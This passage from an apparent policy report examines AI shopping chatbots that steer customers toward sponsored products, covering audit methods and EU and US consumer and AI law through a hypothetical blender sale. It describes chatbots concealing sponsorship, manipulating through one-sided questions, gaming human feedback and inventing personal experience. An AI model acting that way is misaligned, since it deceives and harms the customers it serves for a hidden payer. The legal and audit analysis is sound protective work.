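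The usual statistical test for such pairs, McNemar's, uses only the pairs in which the choice changed. If the sponsor had no effect, about as many choices would move away from the sponsored product as towards it. In *Selective Elicitation*, 12 of the 40 choices moved to the sponsored product under targeted questions and none moved away. By chance, 12 changes would all go the same way only about once in 2,000 tries.

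The result also depends on which model judges the replies. Maier and colleagues had three language models classify the same 1,000 replies, and the share judged to recommend the sponsored flight was 47%, 65% and 71%. In an early version of their test, one judge ran out of space before giving its answer, and the measured rate dropped to 4.7%, low enough that an auditor relying on it would have cleared the models.

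The auditor's choice of which customers to imitate matters just as much. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 percentage points. Tests with only poor travellers would have found little steering. A planner that treats only a few gullible customers badly would be even harder to catch. An audit also has to check more than the final product. In *Selective Elicitation*, every choice stayed within the customer's budget, and one of the audit's own measures could miss the one-sided questions.

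Outsiders usually can't turn off the sponsorship in a shop's chatbot, and Salvi and colleagues note that auditing a system is hard without access to its objectives and logs. Unless the company grants that access or the law requires it, an auditor can only pose as many different customers and check whether the chatbot keeps recommending the same products regardless of what they ask for.

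## What does the law say about chatbots that steer buyers?

Suppose a woman asks an online shop's chatbot for a blender. A manufacturer pays the shop €10 for every sale of one model, and the chatbot plans five turns to sell it to her. It asks what she cooks, and she says soup. It then asks whether she would like a strong motor, the sponsored model's only real advantage, and tells her that weak motors can struggle with raw carrots. It describes an €80 rival as "a basic model" and recommends the sponsored blender at €120. She buys it, though the rival would have made her soup just as well. Everything the chatbot said was true, but it never mentioned the payment.

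In the European Union, the shop has probably broken consumer law but not the AI Act. In the United States, it may have broken federal law, but that would be harder to prove. Neither bans chatbots from planning ahead, so the planning matters mainly as evidence of what the shop was trying to do.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since February 2025. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published the same month, lists four conditions, and a company breaks the ban only if it meets all of them. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the ban.

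The first condition is that someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system. That covers the firm that built the chatbot and the shop that runs it.

Second, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, drawing attention to one thing so that people don't notice another. The question about the motor comes close to this. Deceptive techniques include presenting false or misleading information, so true statements don't automatically protect the shop.

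The Commission reads the word "purposefully" broadly, so a system can fall under the ban if it learned to manipulate because its training rewarded manipulation, even if nobody intended it to. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns to game human feedback, as the booking assistant did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. A shop therefore couldn't defend itself by saying it had only rewarded sales. It would have a better defence if the manipulation was incidental and the software firm had taken proper steps to prevent harm.

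The third condition is that the technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. It must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowing the available options and their risks and benefits. The woman was told about the rival blender but was given no information that would have let her compare the two fairly. A regulator would have to show only that the distortion was likely, not that the shop intended it. If the shop used a planner, the planner's reward and value estimates could help to show the objective, since the Commission accepts that a system can pursue an objective of its own.

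The Commission considers persuasion lawful when it is open about its aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms and the user's own settings count as persuasion, while secretly reading a customer's emotions to offer her more expensive products when she is most likely to buy counts as manipulation. Advertising isn't manipulative in itself. The blender chatbot's questions and its talk of motors would have been ordinary selling if it had disclosed its sponsor, but because it didn't, they count as manipulation by the Commission's standard.

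### Can a €40 loss be significant?

The fourth condition requires that the distorted choice cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The case fails this condition because, at worst, the woman paid €40 too much for a blender that works.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation doesn't cover manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. The test is the likely harm, not the intention, so Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) is only partly right to suggest that the guidelines may permit manipulation that isn't intended to harm anyone. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban can apply when nobody intended to manipulate.

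Small losses arguably count as significant harm when many people bear them. The Act mentions harm to a "group of persons", and the Commission lists the number of people affected and the cumulative effect among the factors that make harm significant. If 100,000 customers each overpay by €40, they lose €4 million in total.

The argument for leaving small purchases out of the AI Act's bans is stronger. The same guidelines say that the effects on individuals should always be material and significant, and that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines (up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher). Consumer law has no such threshold, so it would still protect people making small purchases. A regulator that wanted to use Article 5 against a sales chatbot would do better to start with loans, investments or medical products.

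Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Commission's examples include targeting adverts for predatory financial products at people in severe financial trouble, and it says that temporary problems such as over-indebtedness may count. The payday-loan trials by Maier and colleagues, in which chatbots promoted loans to users with serious money problems, are much closer to what this ban covers than the blender example is.

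The Act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, unless that is obvious. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) lists the Act's transparency obligations as now in effect, following amendments that came into force in July. But a chatbot can meet this requirement by identifying itself as a shopping bot, without disclosing who is paying for it.

### Consumer law reaches further

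The main legal risk for a shop that uses such a chatbot comes from the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The directive covers any trader who targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based, and each member state applies it through national law. Three of its rules are relevant to chatbots that steer buyers.

Article 7 bans misleading omissions. A trader breaks it by leaving out material information that the average consumer needs, or by failing to make the commercial intent of a practice clear when the context doesn't. In either case, the omission must be likely to cause a decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made. The customer here doesn't know that a manufacturer paid for this particular recommendation, even if, as the shop would reply, everyone knows a shop wants to sell blenders. A regulator would have to prove that the manufacturer paid, that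 the shop didn't disclose it, and that this was likely to affect a typical shopper's decision, but not that this woman would have bought the rival.

Article 6 covers misleading actions and can apply even when every fact is correct, if the overall presentation is likely to deceive. Whether calling a rival blender "a basic model" is deceptive depends on what else the chatbot said. The remark may be fair if the blender really is basic. The case for deception would be much stronger if the shop's records showed that the chatbot called every unsponsored blender basic, whatever its quality.

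The directive's blacklist could make the regulator's job easier because it bans practices without requiring proof that they affect buyers. Since 2022, the list has included showing search results without clearly disclosing paid adverts or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. If "I need a blender for soup" counts as a search query and the chatbot's recommendation as a search result, this ban may well apply to the shop. The directive supports this reading by defining ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology the trader uses. The shop could answer that a conversation isn't a list of results, or that the €10 is a reward for sales and not a payment for ranking. No court seems to have ruled on either point.

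An older law, the E-Commerce Directive, also requires online commercial messages to be identifiable as such and to make clear which company they are made for. If the chatbot's praise for the blender counts as the manufacturer's advertising, the shop has probably broken that rule too.

The shop would hold most of the evidence, mainly its contract with the manufacturer and the chatbot's instructions and logs. EU rules on cross-border cases give national consumer authorities the power to demand documents and make test purchases, so they can get evidence that an outside researcher can't.

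### Platforms and ordinary shops

The Digital Services Act looks at first like the natural law for recommender systems, but its most relevant rules cover only some companies.

| Article | What it requires | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | No interface design that deceives or manipulates users | Online platforms |
| 26 | A label on each advert, with the advertiser and whoever paid | Online platforms |
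| 27 | An explanation of the main factors behind recommendations, and of any options to change them | Online platforms |
| 38 | At least one recommender option that doesn't use profiling | Platforms and search engines with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU, once designated |

An online platform stores material from its users and shows it to the public. A marketplace with outside sellers is a platform, but a shop that sells only its own stock usually isn't. Most small companies are also exempt from the first three rules. If the blender shop sells only its own stock, it breaks none of those three. If a large marketplace ran the same chatbot, the undisclosed promotion would probably break Article 26. Article 25 would add less, because it excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers.

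### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive and apply directly in all member states. It would keep the directive's existing bans and add new ones for digital markets. The act isn't law yet. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the act came into force.

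Article 10 would ban manipulative interfaces for every trader, so ordinary shops would be covered as well as platforms. A new blacklist of ten design tricks would include repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Target-driven planners like RTCP could break this rule because they aren't built to stop when a customer refuses. The rule wouldn't help the woman, who never refused the blender. A regulator relying on the general ban would still have to show that the conversation was likely to deceive or manipulate her, or otherwise distort her choice.

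Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for consumers, including a retailer's own shopping assistant. On first use, the customer would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some purchases, or none. But if the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest, the assistant would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the customer had chosen. In Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), lawyers from the Irish firm William Fry call this a duty of loyalty written as a product specification.

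So the blender case may depend on whether the chatbot can place the order itself. If it can, Article 26 would require it to reveal the €10. If it only recommends the blender and the woman uses the ordinary checkout, the article probably wouldn't apply. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that, according to the law firm Bristows, the article would still apply to a chatbot that can buy, even if it asks her to approve the order.

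Critics think the proposal is weak on personal vulnerability. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment favoured a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the article on personalised advertising doesn't include it. A sales agent that profiles adults to find out which arguments will make them overspend, as CSI did in simulation, might therefore fall outside that article, though not outside the general ban on manipulation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the act's recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable, but leave open whether it protects people well enough from AI agents.

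People also disagree about how much new law Europe needs. The European consumer organisation BEUC argued in its position paper *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* that existing law doesn't deal adequately with unfair digital practices. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but that regulators have had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. The blender case supports her point, because the law already seems to cover it but the regulator would have to argue about what a typical shopper understands. A specific ban on undisclosed sponsorship in chat would be much simpler to enforce.

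### The United States

American law has no general equivalent of the AI Act's ban. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, relies instead on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices whatever technology a company uses.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and if the point matters to their choice. An omission can be deceptive, but in *International Harvester*, a 1984 case about tractors, the agency distinguished half-truths from pure silence, which it generally doesn't treat as deceptive. The FTC would need to show that the chatbot's questions and comparison implied impartial advice, which made its silence about the €10 misleading. The shop would argue that customers expect a shop to promote its products. Surveys or tests of what shoppers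 believed could decide the matter.

The FTC's guidance favours the customer. Its Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, call for clear disclosure of any unexpected connection that would affect how much weight people give an endorsement. Under the revision, an endorser need only appear to be a person or organisation. A 2015 policy statement treats an advert as deceptive if its format misleads people into thinking it is something else. In 2013, FTC staff told search engines to distinguish paid results from others, even when a voice assistant reads them aloud. A result read aloud is very close to a chatbot's recommendation. None of these documents is binding, so the agency would still have to prove a breach of Section 5.

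The FTC appears not to have brought a case over a chatbot that secretly steered shoppers to a sponsor. The nearest precedent is probably its case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that the company called its rankings objective and unbiased while selling higher positions to lenders, and LendEDU agreed in 2020 to pay $350,000. That case was easier to make because LendEDU had claimed to be independent, which the blender chatbot did not do.

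The FTC could also call the practice unfair. It would have to show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Small purchases do count here, because under the agency's 1980 policy statement a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. It would be harder to show that the woman couldn't reasonably have avoided the harm, since she could have looked up both blenders before buying.

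Even if the FTC won, the shop might only be ordered to stop. A first breach of Section 5 usually carries no civil penalty, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision took away the agency's main way of getting refunds for buyers. The FTC can seek penalties under its 2024 rule on fake reviews and testimonials, which bans testimonials from people who don't exist. A system like RSO, which can choose to share its "own experience" of a product, would be at greater risk of a penalty under this rule than the blender chatbot, which didn't claim to own the blender.

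State laws written for chatbots mostly concern whether customers know they are talking to a machine. Since 2019, California has banned bots that hide that they are bots to deceive people into a purchase, and Maine passed a similar law for consumer transactions in 2025. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using AI when a customer clearly asks, and doesn't let them blame the AI for a breach of consumer law. A chatbot that says it is an AI but hides its sponsor breaks none of these disclosure rules. States also have general laws against deceptive trade practices, and many of these let customers sue, unlike the FTC Act.

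Another option is to let buyers use their own software. According to lawyers at William Fry, an appeals court in 2026 lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent in a case brought by Amazon. On the evidence before it, the court held that, under federal computer-crime law, the user who directs such an agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. The ruling makes it harder for a shop to use that law to block an assistant that compares blenders for a customer, though it doesn't concern steering.

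### Is disclosure enough?

A chatbot would satisfy most of these rules, or nearly satisfy them, by saying "the manufacturer pays us when you buy this one". The argument for requiring only disclosure is that it is easy, leaves the choice to the customer and doesn't require a regulator to decide which product is better. The Commission's guidelines treat openness as one of the main signs of lawful persuasion. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a think-tank paper from July 2026, also warns against rules so heavy that they hold back useful shopping agents, although it says that waiting too long is now the greater danger.

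Domínguez de Olazábal objects to making people protect themselves from practices that companies design and profit from. She mainly criticizes addictive design, for which the proposed act would largely require an off switch, and argues that offering one should never excuse manipulation. The same objection applies to a sponsorship label. The Commission concedes in a footnote that telling people they are dealing with AI may not always stop deceptive techniques from working, and in the bookshop experiment most people still chose a sponsored book after a warning.

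The critics are right about sales chatbots that control the comparison as well as the pitch because, as with the sponsored book, a label wouldn't tell the customer how good the rival product is. European law's ban on misleading presentation already covers misleading comparisons, even labelled ones. To enforce the ban, a regulator would have to show what the chatbot left out and why that mattered, which is much more work than checking for a label.
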